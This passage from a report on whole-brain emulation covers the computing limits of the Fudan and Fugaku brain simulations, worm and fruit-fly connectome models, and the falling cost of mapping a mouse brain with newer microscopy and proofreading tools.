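Companies already own enough chips for the computation in the table's last row. xAI's Colossus cluster had about 200,000 chips in March 2025, and companies have built larger clusters since. Updating synapses takes about 98% of the arithmetic in that row, so a program that updated them only when spikes arrive, as Carlsmith assumes, would need far less.

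### Why memory is the harder limit

Schons estimates that a human brain model would need about 20,000 GPUs even with the simplest possible neurons, and a mouse model about 20. A simple human emulation would need at most 4,500 GPUs for its arithmetic. The rest would be needed mainly for their memory, and Schons expects them to spend most of their time moving data.

One H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory. If a human brain has 260 to 520 trillion synapses, storing one byte for each would take 3,250 to 6,500 chips. So a single chip cannot run a program that keeps a separate number for every synapse, even if it does enough arithmetic to match the brain.

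The data must also reach the part of the chip that does the arithmetic. An H100 reads about 3.35 terabytes per second from its memory, so reading all 80 gigabytes once takes 24 milliseconds. A program that updated every synapse each millisecond would therefore run at least 24 times slower than real time, however fast the arithmetic was. If each synapse takes up four bytes and needs one multiplication and one addition, the chip can fetch enough data for about 1.7 × 10¹² FLOP/s, or 2.5% of its ordinary rate. AI systems avoid much of this waste by reading a connection strength once and applying it to many examples, but a model of a single brain uses each strength only once per update.

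Links between chips are the third limit. Computers can update neurons separately, but synapses require distant parts of the model to exchange spikes constantly. Wang and Aimone (2024) write in *On the path toward brain-scale simulations* that this communication quickly takes more resources than computing the neurons. The problem is much smaller for insects because, according to the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, a whole insect-scale nervous system fits on one GPU.

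### The Fudan simulation

The Fudan University model is the best test of these limits at human scale. In *Simulation and assimilation of the digital human brain*, Lu, Du and colleagues (2024) spread 86 billion simple spiking neurons and 47.8 trillion synapses over 14,012 GPUs with 16 gigabytes of memory each. The neurons averaged about 560 synapses each, which Schons rounds to 600. Nearly 69 billion of the neurons were in the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain, and each received a tenth as many connections as a neuron in the cortex.

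Memory determined how many neurons fit on each GPU. Together, the GPUs had about 224 terabytes of memory, or 4.7 bytes per synapse. At the same rate, 260 to 520 trillion synapses would need 1.2 to 2.4 petabytes, the memory of 15,000 to 30,000 H100s. Schons's figure of 20,000 falls within this range.

To reduce traffic between GPUs, Lu and colleagues placed closely connected neurons on the same GPU where they could, which cut the heaviest traffic by up to about half. They also sorted the GPUs into groups, each with a bridge that forwarded spikes to other groups, so fewer GPUs had to contact each other directly.

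Even so, the model ran far slower than a brain. One second of activity took 65 seconds to compute when neurons fired about 7 times per second, 79 seconds at 15 spikes per second and 119 seconds at 30. The widely quoted speed of 1/120 of real time is for the highest of these firing rates, whereas real cortical neurons probably fire less than twice per second on average. But lower firing rates would not help much, since extending a straight line through the two fastest results to zero firing still gives more than 50 seconds of computing per simulated second.

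Arithmetic can account for little of that time. Wang and Aimone put the machine's speed at about a tenth of an exascale computer's, or 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, so in 65 seconds it could have performed 6.5 × 10¹⁸ operations. In one second of brain activity, 47.8 trillion synapses each receive 7 spikes, which at Carlsmith's 1 to 100 operations per spike requires between 3 × 10¹⁴ and 3 × 10¹⁶ operations. Updating the neurons themselves adds more, but on any plausible count the total is about 1% or less of what the GPUs could do.

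Wang and Aimone, who work at Sandia National Laboratories and took no part in the project, conclude that today's largest computers are roughly big enough to model every synapse in the brain. They say the run captured about a tenth of the brain's synapses. Their own figure of 1,000 trillion synapses would make it closer to a twentieth, but a tenth is reasonable if the true number is nearer 500 trillion.

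The run provides much less evidence about whether the model behaved like a brain. Lu and colleagues compared the model with functional MRI scans, which track blood oxygen as an indirect sign of neural activity in small blocks of tissue called voxels. At rest, the model's signals correlated with those of the scanned brain at 0.93 on average. However, the researchers had adjusted the strength of the synapses until the signals matched, and an average cortical voxel contained about 830,000 model neurons, so many different circuits could produce the same average signal. They had also done this fitting on a version with only 200 million neurons, then carried the settings over to the full model.

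They also tested the model on a visual task in which a person rated images from 0 to 10. The model's activity correlated with the person's brain activity at 0.52 on average, and at about 0.98 in the primary visual cortex. The high value is unsurprising because the researchers derived the model's input from activity in the person's own visual cortex during the task. They then fitted a simple statistical formula to predict ratings from the person's brain activity, and applied it to the model's activity. The predictions correlated with the real ratings at 0.575. So the model's activity retained some information about the images, but the model did not view or rate them itself.

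Slow speed would seriously limit a model that learned. Wang and Aimone point out that learning unfolds over seconds and synapses restructure over months, so researchers would ideally run a brain model much faster than real time. At 1/65 of natural speed, one month of brain activity takes more than five years to simulate.

### A mouse cortex in more detail

In 2025 a team led by Anton Arkhipov of the Allen Institute and Tadashi Yamazaki of the University of Electro-Communications in Tokyo took the opposite approach, simulating far fewer neurons in far more detail. The University of Electro-Communications (2025) describes a model of the whole mouse cortex on Fugaku, with almost ten million neurons, 26 billion synapses and 86 connected regions. The Allen Institute's *One of world's most detailed virtual brain simulations* describes how the model divides each neuron's branching tree into many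 compartments and tracks voltage and ion flow in each. One second of activity took about 32 seconds to compute, according to the blog post *Simulation of How Brain Works* (2025).

This shows that detailed modelling is possible at the scale of a small mammal's cortex. The model covers about a seventh of the mouse's neurons. Its wiring cannot be a copy of any particular animal's, because nobody has yet mapped every synapse in a mouse cortex.

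A rough comparison with the Fudan run suggests that the extra detail requires far more computing power. If the simulation used all of Fugaku, running it at natural speed would take about 1.4 × 10¹² FLOP/s of rated computing power per neuron. The Fudan model would need about 8 × 10⁷ FLOP/s per neuron at its lowest firing rate, roughly 19,000 times less. At Fugaku's rate, a human brain would need about 10²³ FLOP/s, equivalent to more than 100,000 exascale computers. Better software could reduce this estimate a great deal, since it is based on the machines' rated capacity rather than the arithmetic they performed. Still, the estimate falls within the range of 10²¹ to 10²⁴ FLOP/s that Carlsmith's figures give for detailed models of cortical cells.

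### Power and neuromorphic machines

One H100 draws up to 700 watts, as much as 35 human brains at 20 watts each. The 20,000 chips needed for a simple model of the human brain would draw about 14 megawatts before cooling, as much as 700,000 brains. Fugaku draws about 30 megawatts. If the mouse simulation occupied the whole machine, simulating each second of mouse brain activity used about as much energy as a human brain uses in a year and a half.

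Whether brains compute more efficiently than chips depends on the estimate of how much computation brains do. An H100 performs about 1.4 × 10¹² low-precision operations per joule. At Carlsmith's central estimate of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, a brain performs 5 × 10¹³ operations per joule, about 35 times as many. At the bottom of his range, it performs only 5 × 10¹¹, which makes the chip more efficient. The comparison is clearer for emulation, because even the simple human model would use vastly more energy than a brain does.

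Neuromorphic chips are designed to narrow this gap by working more like neurons. They store connection strengths next to the circuits that use them, and most of the circuits stay idle until a spike arrives. Wang and Aimone suggest that brain simulations may need to move toward this kind of hardware as they include more varied and detailed neurons, because GPUs work best when every unit does the same thing.

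Intel's Hala Point was announced in 2024 and installed at Sandia, where Wang and Aimone work. It holds up to 1.15 billion neurons and 128 billion synapses and draws at most 2,600 watts. In 2025 Zhejiang University in China announced Darwin Monkey, which has more than 2 billion neurons and over 100 billion synapses and draws about 2,000 watts. Counting neurons alone, 75 copies of Hala Point would equal a human brain and draw about 200 kilowatts. But Hala Point has only about 110 synapses per neuron, so storing 260 to 520 trillion synapses would take 2,000 to 4,000 copies, drawing 5 to 11 megawatts. That is not much less than the 14 megawatts for 20,000 GPUs. However, Intel says Hala Point can run its neurons up to 20 times faster than biological ones, while the GPUs would have trouble running in real time.

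## What is still unknown about how brains work?

The worm *C. elegans* has about 300 neurons, and biologists have had its connectome since 1986, but nobody has built a faithful emulation of the animal.

A 2025 history of attempts to simulate the worm, published in the magazine Asterisk, begins with a 1991 model of how it crawls. In 2004 a group at Hiroshima University released a virtual worm that reacted to pokes on its head. The group didn't know the electrical properties of the worm's neurons, so they used machine learning to find values that produced the right reaction. The OpenWorm project started in 2011 to model the whole animal. That year David Dalrymple, who had a similar project at MIT, wrote that he would be "Extremely Surprised" if the problem were still open in 2020. He abandoned his project in 2012. According to the article, OpenWorm has made no substantial progress towards a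 realistic brain in ten years because of a lack of data. Its writer, who also works on simulating the worm, thinks the tools to collect that data now exist.

### What a wiring diagram leaves out

A connectome doesn't show how strongly one neuron drives another, and it gives only limited evidence of whether the effect is to excite or inhibit. It also doesn't show how much charge a cell's membrane stores or which ion channels the cell has, which determine how the cell responds. Researchers measure these properties by patch clamping, in which they attach an electrode to a living cell. They can measure about three neurons at once, and in the worm they must first cut through its tough outer layer and hold the animal still.

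Chemical signals that travel outside the synapses are also missing from the map. The worm has more than 300 neuropeptides and about 150 receptors for them, and biologists have found 461 neuropeptide-receptor pairs that work together. Some neuropeptides act over hours, but the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* describes one that triggers responses within seconds. In Randi and colleagues' test of the worm's wiring, many fast effects of one neuron on another depended on the packets that carry neuropeptides. As of 2025, no simulation of the worm included neuropeptides.

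Recordings from living worms could fill some of these gaps. Atanas and colleagues recorded about 150 head neurons, half of the nervous system, in some 60 freely moving worms for 16 minutes each. But researchers can't simply combine such recordings with the 1986 map, a composite of five animals, because two worms of the same age and sex can differ in 40% to 50% of their synaptic connections. Nobody knows how much these differences matter for behaviour.

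BAAIWorm, published by Zhao and colleagues in 2024, includes more of this biology than earlier models. The preprint, *MetaWorm*, describes a model of the brain linked to a model of the body and its surroundings, with signals passing in both directions. The brain has 136 neurons, each divided into compartments less than two micrometres long, with 14 types of ion channel. The body is a mesh of 3,341 tetrahedra with 96 muscles. The virtual worm follows a chemical gradient with a realistic zigzag crawl.

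However, much of the model is guesswork constrained by data. Zhao and colleagues checked five neurons against patch-clamp recordings and gave the others parameters according to their function. They then used an optimisation procedure to adjust the synapses until the correlations between neurons resembled those in recordings, without requiring each synapse to match its known transmitter. Many different settings could pass that test. Removing the connections disrupted the model's activity and forward motion, but almost any network would fail without its connections. *Mechanistic bridges from receptors to whole-brain dynamics* (2026) describes BAAIWorm as a model of one kind of behaviour rather than a digital twin of the nervous system, which seems right because it includes only 45% of the worm's neurons.

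Simeon and colleagues left out the biophysics and trained artificial neural networks on recordings from 284 worms to predict the neurons' future activity. The predictions stayed accurate for at most about 20 seconds. Extending that to about two minutes would require recordings from roughly 8,400 worms. Even then the result would be a simulation, because the networks do not copy the causes of the activity.

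### A fly brain with one adjustable number

In their 2024 fruit fly model, Shiu and colleagues used very simple cells and took almost everything else from the connectome. Each neuron is a "leaky integrate-and-fire" unit, whose voltage *v* rises with its input *g* and otherwise leaks back towards its resting value *v*₀:

τₘ dv/dt = (v₀ − v) + g  and  τₛ dg/dt = −g

*Specific, cumulative and reversible odour learning in a whole-brain connectome model* (Asis, 2026), a preprint that reuses the model, lists the parameters. The voltage rests at −52 millivolts, and the neuron fires at −45. The time constants τₘ and τₛ are 20 and 5 milliseconds. A spike that arrives through *n* synapses raises *g* by 0.275 × *n* millivolts if the sending neuron is excitatory and lowers it by the same amount if it is inhibitory. After firing, the neuron returns to rest and cannot fire again for 2.2 milliseconds.

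Because the voltage leaks, each synapse's push raises it by only 0.043 millivolts at the peak, about 16% of the push's full size. A single spike must therefore arrive through about 160 synapses to raise a resting neuron's voltage by the 7 millivolts it needs to fire. *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome* (2026), which uses the same equations, gives the same figure.

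The 0.275 is the only number Shiu and colleagues fitted. They chose it so that when sugar-sensing neurons fired 100 times a second, a motor neuron that extends the fly's proboscis (feeding tube) fired at about 80% of its maximum rate. The model still worked when they changed the number by 30%.

To test the model, Shiu and colleagues switched on the model's neurons that sense sugar, water, bitter tastes or movements of the antennae, and noted which other neurons responded. They then compared the results with experiments in living flies, in which they imaged neurons, silenced them or activated them with light. According to the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, which Shiu co-wrote, the model was right on 91% of 164 predictions.

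That is impressive for such simple neurons, and it shows that the wiring alone carries a lot of information about what a circuit does. But the tests concentrated on feeding and grooming, two circuits biologists already knew well. Shiu and colleagues had also used the feeding circuit to set the model's one free number, and their 164 predictions left most of the model's 127,400 neurons untested.

The model also leaves out a good deal of biology. Its neurons are silent unless stimulated, whereas many real neurons fire without stimulation. It has no gap junctions, and it treats dopamine, serotonin and octopamine as ordinary excitatory signals. A 2026 review, *Connectomes*, calls this kind of model a twin of the wiring. It notes that synaptic strength probably doesn't rise in proportion to the number of synapses, and that errors in predicting a neuron's transmitter carry over into the simulation.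 Because the model also ignores dendrites, the review considers it reliable for groups of neurons but not for single cells.

A missing detail can completely change a model's output. Asis found that different odours activated almost the same neurons in the model, with an average overlap of 96%. The cause was 44 neurons in the antennal lobe, the first stage of smell processing. In a living fly, some of the excitation there travels through gap junctions, which the model cannot represent. Asis reversed the sign of those neurons' outputs, which cut the overlap to 6% but left too few cells active at the next stage. Asis then multiplied the connections to that stage by eight. These changes let the model tell odours apart, but they are not measurements of anything in a fly.

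A model of a fly has done well, while the much smaller worm has proved hard to model for decades. This is partly because the tests differ, since predicting which neurons respond to sugar is easier than reproducing an animal's whole behaviour. The worm also relies heavily on smoothly varying voltages and on chemical signals outside synapses, which a map of synapses captures poorly. The trouble with modelling the worm may therefore overstate how hard it is to model animals whose neurons mostly spike.

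### Has anyone uploaded a fly?

In March 2026 the start-up Eon Systems released a video of a virtual fly that walks around a sandpit looking for banana and occasionally stops to groom itself. *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* describes a cloud of moving dots beside the fly, captioned "simultaneous brain emulation". In *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly*, the company's chief executive, Andregg (2026), claimed "91% behavior accuracy" from four ingredients: the graph of connections, synapse counts as connection strengths, a map of excitatory and inhibitory neurons, and leaky integrate-and-fire cells. These are the ingredients of Shiu's model, which the company had attached to a simulated body. The 91% appears to be the score from Shiu's tests, which did not measure how accurately a virtual fly walks or searches for food.

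Two days later, Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) described the fly as a work in progress and a first step. Carboncopies, a foundation that promotes brain emulation, responded to the claims by calling for careful definitions and agreed criteria for success.

Eon's model meets part of the definition of an emulation, because its connections come from a real fly and it includes about 90% of the brain's neurons. But every neuron in the model has the same electrical properties, whereas even a minimal emulation should represent different types of cell. The map also covers only the brain, so it leaves out the ventral nerve cord, which controls the fly's legs and does a similar job to the spinal cord. Anyone who wants the model to walk has to supply a substitute. In an embodied version of the model, Asis used a hand-written rule to convert the brain's output signals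 into a leg rhythm.

Realistic movement is weak evidence about the brain behind it. In another 2026 experiment, researchers connected a model of the worm's nervous system to a virtual fly body and trained a separate network to turn the worm's motor signals into leg movements. The virtual body walked convincingly like a fly, even though worms have no legs, because the trained network produced the walking.

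*Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome* partly avoids both problems, since its model includes the nerve cord and keeps Shiu's parameters without training. The model still gives every neuron the same properties, and its map has gaps. Kenyon cells, which store odour memories, average about 37 outgoing links in this map and about 200 in an earlier one. Eon and its successors have built useful brain models with bodies, but nobody has yet uploaded a fly.

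### From milliseconds to days

The missing biology operates on several timescales. This table compares what researchers would need to know with what Shiu's model assumes.

| Timescale | What researchers would need to know | What the fly model assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Milliseconds | How each neuron responds to its inputs, how strong each synapse is, and which cells have electrical links | Identical neurons, strength proportional to synapse count, no electrical links |
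| Seconds to hours | Where chemical signals spread and how they change a circuit | No spread outside synapses |
| Minutes to days | How activity strengthens or weakens synapses | Nothing changes |
| Days and longer | Which connections grow or disappear | Nothing changes |

At the fastest scale, researchers could stimulate each neuron and record its effect on every other. A fly has about 20 billion pairs to test, counting each direction separately. Pospisil and colleagues proposed testing only the roughly 0.01% of pairs that share a synapse, or about two million. This assumes that neurons without a synapse between them have little direct effect on each other, and the worm experiments give reason to doubt that. The search would also miss electrical links, known as gap junctions. *The Drosophila connectome reveals axo-axonic synapses on descending neurons* notes that no gap junctions were detected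 in the electron microscope map it used, which covers a male fly's nerve cord.

Researchers can also infer missing values from the job a circuit does. Lappalainen and colleagues modelled about 45,000 neurons in the fly's visual system. They kept the wiring fixed and trained the electrical properties of each cell type until the network could detect motion in film clips. The trained model then reproduced known features of real neurons, including which direction of movement certain cells respond to most strongly. This is good evidence that a connectome and a well-chosen task can together determine much of how a circuit's neurons behave. The method is harder to apply to parts of the brain whose job nobody can specify so precisely.

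Over seconds to hours, chemical signals can change what a circuit does without rewiring it. Hungry flies often choose cooler places than well-fed ones, and females become unreceptive for a time after mating. A model that works for a hungry fly may therefore fail for the same fly after a meal. Neuropeptides are one class of these signals, and the fly has about 50 genes for their precursors. Researchers have sensors that track acetylcholine, dopamine and serotonin in flies, but they cannot yet follow most neuropeptides in a living brain.

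### Why a fixed model cannot learn

When stimulation stops in Shiu's model, a neuron's voltage falls almost to rest within about a tenth of a second. Unless some activity keeps circulating, the model retains no trace of the stimulation, so it will respond to an odour the same way tomorrow whether or not a shock followed that odour today.

To give the model a memory, someone has to add a rule for changing its synapses. Asis, an independent researcher, did this for the part of the fly's brain that learns about odours. Each odour activates a small set of Kenyon cells, which connect to output neurons that steer the fly towards or away from the smell. In living flies, dopamine that arrives with an odour weakens the synapses from the active Kenyon cells. Asis applied a rule of this kind to 18,674 connections, changing the strength *w* of those onto "approach" neurons after each punishment:

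Δw = −η × e × d × w₀

Here *e* is the Kenyon cell's firing rate, *d* is the firing rate of the dopamine neurons, *w*₀ is the original strength and η is 5 × 10⁻⁶. If a Kenyon cell fires 20 times a second and the dopamine neurons fire 100 times, the synapse loses 1% of its original strength. A slow recovery term offsets some of the loss.

After 30 pairings of an odour with punishment, the "approach" neurons' response to the odour fell from 11.3 to 0.3 spikes per second. Asis measured avoidance as the difference in firing between "avoid" and "approach" neurons. Avoidance rose by 11.05 spikes per second for the punished odour but by only 1.43 for an unpunished one. With the rule switched off, the response to the punished odour hardly changed.

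Asis then tried to make the virtual fly unlearn and relearn the same association. The fly got stuck after one cycle under a rule that could only weaken synapses, but completed all four under a rule that also strengthened a synapse when dopamine arrived before the odour. Both rules ran on the same wiring, so nobody could have chosen between them by studying the map. Asis took both rules from earlier experiments on living flies.

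This is a preprint by a single author, and the code for the relearning test is not public. The model has no sensors for pain, so Asis delivered the punishment by stimulating dopamine neurons directly. Some results depended on arbitrary choices. In one run, learning a second odour sped up the loss of the first memory if the model excluded connections with fewer than five synapses, but not if it included them. The work therefore shows that the fly's wiring can support this kind of learning, but not that flies learn by exactly this rule.

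Electron microscopy can't reveal the plasticity rule either. Such a rule links a neuron's activity to a later change in its synapses, so researchers need to see the same synapse before and after the activity. Making a connectome destroys the brain, so it shows the synapses at only one moment. Comparing a trained animal with an untrained one helps only if the differences due to training stand out from those between individuals. Even in the worm, whose nervous system is stereotyped, up to half of the synaptic connections can differ between individuals. Researchers can watch individual synapses change in living tissue, but only a small sample at a time, and they cannot assume that every type of synapse follows the same rule.

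### Where are memories stored?

Neuroscientists have good evidence that long-term memories depend on lasting physical structure. Surgeons sometimes cool patients until their brains' electrical activity stops, and the patients keep their memories. Drugs that block protein production disrupt a new memory if given to an animal around the time of training, but don't affect recall if given six or more days later. Researchers have also made animals recall a specific memory by using light to activate the neurons involved. But they haven't established which features of those neurons and synapses hold the information. For example, the small spines that carry many synapses disappear from certain neurons in the cold and grow back in the same places when the cells warm up, so something else must preserve their positions.

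Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie (2025), in *What are memories made of?*, surveyed 312 neuroscientists about how brains store memories. Of these, 70.5% agreed that long-term memories consist mainly of lasting changes in neuronal connections and synaptic strengths, rather than molecular or subcellular details. Participants disagreed about how finely one would need to measure a brain to read a memory from it. Most thought the measurements would need to capture cell structures about 500 nanometres across, but not the positions of individual atoms. There was no consensus on the scales in between, though a majority thought the types and locations of individual biomolecules would matter in at least some cases.

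That last answer is compatible with the 70.5%, although the two seem to conflict. A synapse's strength depends partly on the number and type of its receptor molecules, so determining that strength might require measuring molecules. If so, today's electron microscope maps lack much of what an emulation of an individual would need.

Participants were also divided on whether someone could in principle read a specific memory from a complete static snapshot of a brain, including its biomolecules: 45.6% agreed and 32.1% disagreed. For a brain perfectly preserved with existing chemical methods, the median estimate was a 41% chance that it would retain enough information to decode at least some memories. Few participants may have given an estimate near that median, since the answers clustered around 10% and 75%.

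Neuroscientists' median estimate of the chance that an emulation could reproduce an animal's long-term memories was 40% if researchers had its preserved brain and recordings only from other members of the species. It rose to 62% if they had also recorded from that animal while it was alive. These are opinions about experiments nobody has done, but the difference suggests that many neuroscientists doubt that structure alone determines how a particular brain behaves. Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues compare memory with genetics, where biologists know that three-letter sequences of DNA specify the parts of a protein, but nobody has found the equivalent for memory.

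### Would complete data explain a brain?

In 2017, Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording tested whether the methods of neuroscience could explain a system that engineers already understood. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, they studied a simulation of the MOS 6502, a 1970s chip with 3,510 transistors, while it ran Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. They had its full wiring diagram and could record every transistor at every moment.

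When Jonas and Kording disabled a chip's transistors one at a time, they found some that were needed by only one of the video games it ran. These transistors performed simple operations, such as steps in addition, that the game depended on, but a neuroscientist might conclude that they were specific to Donkey Kong. Jonas and Kording also looked for transistors whose activity tracked the brightness of the screen, and for patterns across the whole chip. They found plenty of structure, but it did not reveal how the chip processes information. They concluded that neuroscience might fail to explain brains even with unlimited data, unless its methods of analysis improve.

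The comparison is somewhat unfair to neuroscience, because methods that mislead on a chip can still work on parts of a brain. A chip reuses the same few components for almost everything, whereas brains have many types of cell, some with specialised jobs. In flies, silencing or activating particular cell types has helped researchers work out how feeding and grooming circuits operate, and Shiu's model later reproduced many of those findings.

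Explaining a system is a different goal from copying it. Enthusiasts built the simulation of the 6502 microprocessor by photographing the chip and reconstructing its transistors and wires from the images, much as biologists reconstruct a connectome. Their copy could run Donkey Kong without anyone working out which parts of the chip the game used. But they already knew what a transistor does, and neuroscientists do not yet have an equally exact description of a neuron or a synapse.

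## How fast are the tools for mapping and recording brains improving?

A brain model needs two kinds of data: a map of the wiring, which researchers make from dead tissue, and recordings of activity in living animals. Mapping has better prospects because researchers can divide a brain's slices among many microscopes and take years to image them, whereas a full recording has to capture every neuron at once in a living animal.

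### From tissue to wiring diagram

To make a connectome, researchers fix the brain with chemicals that hold its structure in place, and stain it with heavy metals so that cell membranes stand out. They cut it into slices a few tens of nanometres thick (a nanometre is a millionth of a millimetre) and image each slice with an electron microscope. Software then aligns the images and traces each neuron from one slice to the next. Finally, people proofread the result to correct the software's mistakes.

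The slices have to be thin because the finest nerve fibres are about 50 nanometres wide. At 20 nanometres per slice, a fibre one millimetre long runs through 50,000 images. If the software follows the fibre correctly from one image to the next 99.99% of the time, and its errors are independent, its chance of reaching the end without a mistake is less than 1%.

Such fine images are also slow to collect. According to the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, a mouse brain of 500 cubic millimetres contains about 5 × 10¹⁷ blocks ten nanometres across. Twenty of the fastest electron microscopes, which scan with 91 beams at once, would need about four years to image them all. A human brain has roughly 2,400 times the volume, and imaging one within a decade would take about 30,000 microscopes. The images of a mouse brain would fill about an exabyte, or a million terabytes, but researchers have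 compressed such data 128-fold without harming the later tracing.

Proofreading costs more than any other step. The software that traces neurons makes split errors, which break one neuron into pieces, and merge errors, which join parts of different neurons. *Functional connectomics spanning multiple areas of mouse visual cortex* describes a map of about a cubic millimetre of mouse brain. By September 2024, the map contained 1,046,656 corrections, but proofreaders had finished only about 1,700 of its roughly 100,000 neurons.

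A fly neuron takes 20 to 30 minutes to proofread, but Schons estimates that a mouse neuron takes 40 hours or more because it is larger and has far more branches. At $10 an hour, 40 hours costs $400, and laboratories that buy the service pay $500 to $1,000. These figures are for the nearby branches of pyramidal cells, which are among the hardest neurons to trace, so an average mouse neuron may cost less.

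### What a billion-dollar map would require

The total cost of mapping a neuron fell from about $16,500 for the worm to about $100 for the young zebrafish. Proofreading alone costs as much as $1,000 for a mouse neuron.

A budget of $1 billion allows about $14 per neuron for a mouse, which has 70 million neurons, and 1.2 cents per neuron for a human, who has 86 billion. Schons rounds these thresholds to $10 and $0.01. The cost per neuron would have to fall from $1,000 by a factor of about 70 for the mouse and 86,000 for the human, and the budget must also cover imaging and computing. A human map is more likely to have a far larger budget. At $1 per neuron, it would cost $86 billion, close to the $100 billion threshold that Zanichelli and colleagues use.

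### Enlarging the tissue

Ordinary light microscopes cannot separate objects closer together than about 250 nanometres, which is why connectomics has depended on electron microscopes. Expansion microscopy, introduced in 2015, avoids this limit by enlarging the tissue. Researchers embed a slice in a gel that swells in water and pulls the tissue apart evenly. Routine methods enlarge the tissue 4 to 16 times in each direction, and some recent ones reach 40 times. After a 20-fold expansion, a fibre 50 nanometres wide becomes a micrometre wide, which is large enough for an ordinary light microscope to resolve.

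In 2025 Tavakoli and colleagues used a method of this kind, LICONN, to trace neurons in mouse cortex and hippocampus about as accurately as with electron microscopy. Their standard light microscope imaged 0.001 cubic millimetres in six and a half hours. At that rate, imaging a whole mouse brain would take about 370 years, compared with about 80 years on a single 91-beam electron microscope. But the light microscope is much cheaper, and faster optics could image the same samples.

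Researchers can also stain expanded tissue to map particular proteins, whereas electron microscope images are grey. LICONN distinguished excitatory from inhibitory synapses this way and showed gap junctions, which most existing maps miss.

### Giving each neuron a barcode

The nonprofit E11 Bio wants to make neurons easier to tell apart. Viruses deliver genes that make each neuron produce a random combination of protein tags, which acts as a barcode. Researchers then expand the tissue and stain for the tags in several rounds, so that each neuron appears in its own combination of colours. If a slice is missing or damaged, software can match the barcodes on either side of the gap instead of guessing which fibres continue across it.

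*A roadmap to scale connectomics to entire mammalian brains* (Payne, 2024) describes a test in mouse hippocampus with 18 tags. Each tag is either present or absent, so there are 2¹⁸, or 262,144, possible combinations. An earlier method, Brainbow, gave about 100 distinguishable colours. E11 Bio (2025) estimates that its barcodes are more than 750 times as diverse as those of previous multicolour methods.

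Barcodes can be useful even when some neurons share them, because software mainly needs to distinguish neurons that lie close together. The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* calculates that with 25 tags, about 10 million of a human brain's 80 billion neurons would have the same barcode as a neuron they form a synapse with. The neurons' positions could help to tell many of them apart.

Getting the barcodes into the neurons is a bigger problem. One of the better viruses for injection into the bloodstream reaches only 5% to 20% of the brain's cells, and the tags must also spread evenly along every branch. Researchers still have to trace neurons without barcodes by their shape. Barcodes have made tracing easier in small samples, but they cannot yet replace proofreading across a whole brain.

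### How much work does PATHFINDER save?

Google's PATHFINDER, which Januszewski and colleagues described in a 2025 preprint, automates more of the proofreading. It generates many possible ways to join fragments into whole neurons. A separate network then scores how plausible the shape is over a larger stretch of each candidate. This network was trained on thousands of neurons that people had checked, so it can reject a join that looks reasonable up close but would give a neuron two cell bodies or an impossible branch.

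Januszewski and colleagues reported that PATHFINDER made about a tenth as many errors in tracing nerve fibres as earlier software, and made proofreading up to 84 times as fast. If the full 84-fold gain applied to a neuron that now costs $1,000 to proofread, the cost would fall to about $12. A billion-dollar mouse map has a budget of about $14 per neuron, so that would leave $2 for everything else. If proofreading now costs $400 per neuron, the cost would fall to about $5.

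But the 84-fold gain is measured against earlier estimates of the work a whole mouse brain would take, not against another team's work on the same tissue. The preprint also tested only one volume of mouse cortex, and the images were unusually good. Missing slices and other imaging defects cause many of the errors that people have to fix, so the gain could be smaller on ordinary data.

The reported savings from other tools are smaller. In *Autoproof*, Huang, Katz and colleagues (2025) trained a system on people's corrections to a map of the male fruit fly. They found it could provide 90% of the benefit of one proofreading procedure at 20% of the cost. It also attached 200,000 loose fragments to neurons, which would have taken a person four years, but this raised the completeness of the map's connections by only 1.3 percentage points. *Probe-EM* (2026), which needs no training for the task,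 cut manual proofreading time by 33.4%.

These savings of 84-fold, fivefold and 1.5-fold can't be used to rank the tools because they come from different tissue, tasks and starting points. They suggest, though, that the 84-fold result is exceptional and needs confirmation on other datasets. An expert interviewed for the report described a fivefold improvement on a newer set of mouse images, which would lower the cost of proofreading from about $400 to $80 per neuron.

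### A mouse map for $10 billion or $100 million

In 2023 Wellcome, a British foundation that funds health research, published *Scaling up connectomics*, a plan for mapping a whole mouse brain with electron microscopes, with a goal of 10 to 15 years. The plan estimates that proofreading with the tools of the time might take about 100,000 person-years. Schons reports that the plan would cost $200–300 million for imaging and $7–21 billion for proofreading, and take up to 17 years in total. Asimov Press' *Barcoding Brains* gives rounder figures of $10 billion and 15 years.

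The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, citing the same plan, gives a proofreading cost of "upwards of $1 billion". Different assumptions about wages could explain much of the difference. At $10 an hour and 2,000 hours a year, 100,000 person-years cost $2 billion. A total of $7–21 billion implies $70,000 to $210,000 per person-year, which is closer to the cost of employing a scientist in a rich country.

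Schons now thinks the mouse brain could be mapped in about five years for $100 million, based on expansion microscopy, barcodes and PATHFINDER. Payne made a similar forecast for E11 Bio in December 2024: a 100-fold fall in cost and a mouse connectome within five years. In Payne's version of the Wellcome estimate, proofreading accounts for over 95% of the total. Eliminating 95% of the cost would make the project 20 times cheaper, so a 100-fold fall would also require the remaining steps to become five times cheaper.

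Payne expects larger savings. Wellcome's plan budgets $300 million for imaging and $800 million for aligning the images and tracing the neurons. Payne predicts that light microscopes will cut the imaging cost tenfold and that more efficient software will cut the cost of alignment and tracing by a factor of 10 to 100. Together, these steps would then cost between $38 million and $110 million. If the whole map is to cost $100 million, that leaves at most $62 million for proofreading, and possibly nothing.

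PATHFINDER would not quite bring proofreading within that limit. Schons says it allows proofreading of 67,200 cubic micrometres an hour. At that rate, a mouse brain would still take 7.4 million hours, or about 3,700 person-years. That is 27 times less than Wellcome's estimate, rather than 84 times less, because the two figures start from different baselines. The proofreading would cost about $74 million at $10 an hour, but at least $260 million at the labour costs implied by Wellcome's totals.

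The savings also may not combine. PATHFINDER's result comes from electron microscope images, and imaging alone would cost two or three times the $100 million budget for a whole mouse brain. The cheaper method uses light microscopes, and nobody has yet shown an 84-fold gain with those. Schons gives a higher estimate later in the same essay, with a first mouse connectome costing in the low hundreds of millions of dollars and later ones in the tens of millions. That estimate seems easier to defend, though it also assumes that automation will do nearly all the proofreading.

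### Which maps were complete by September 2026?

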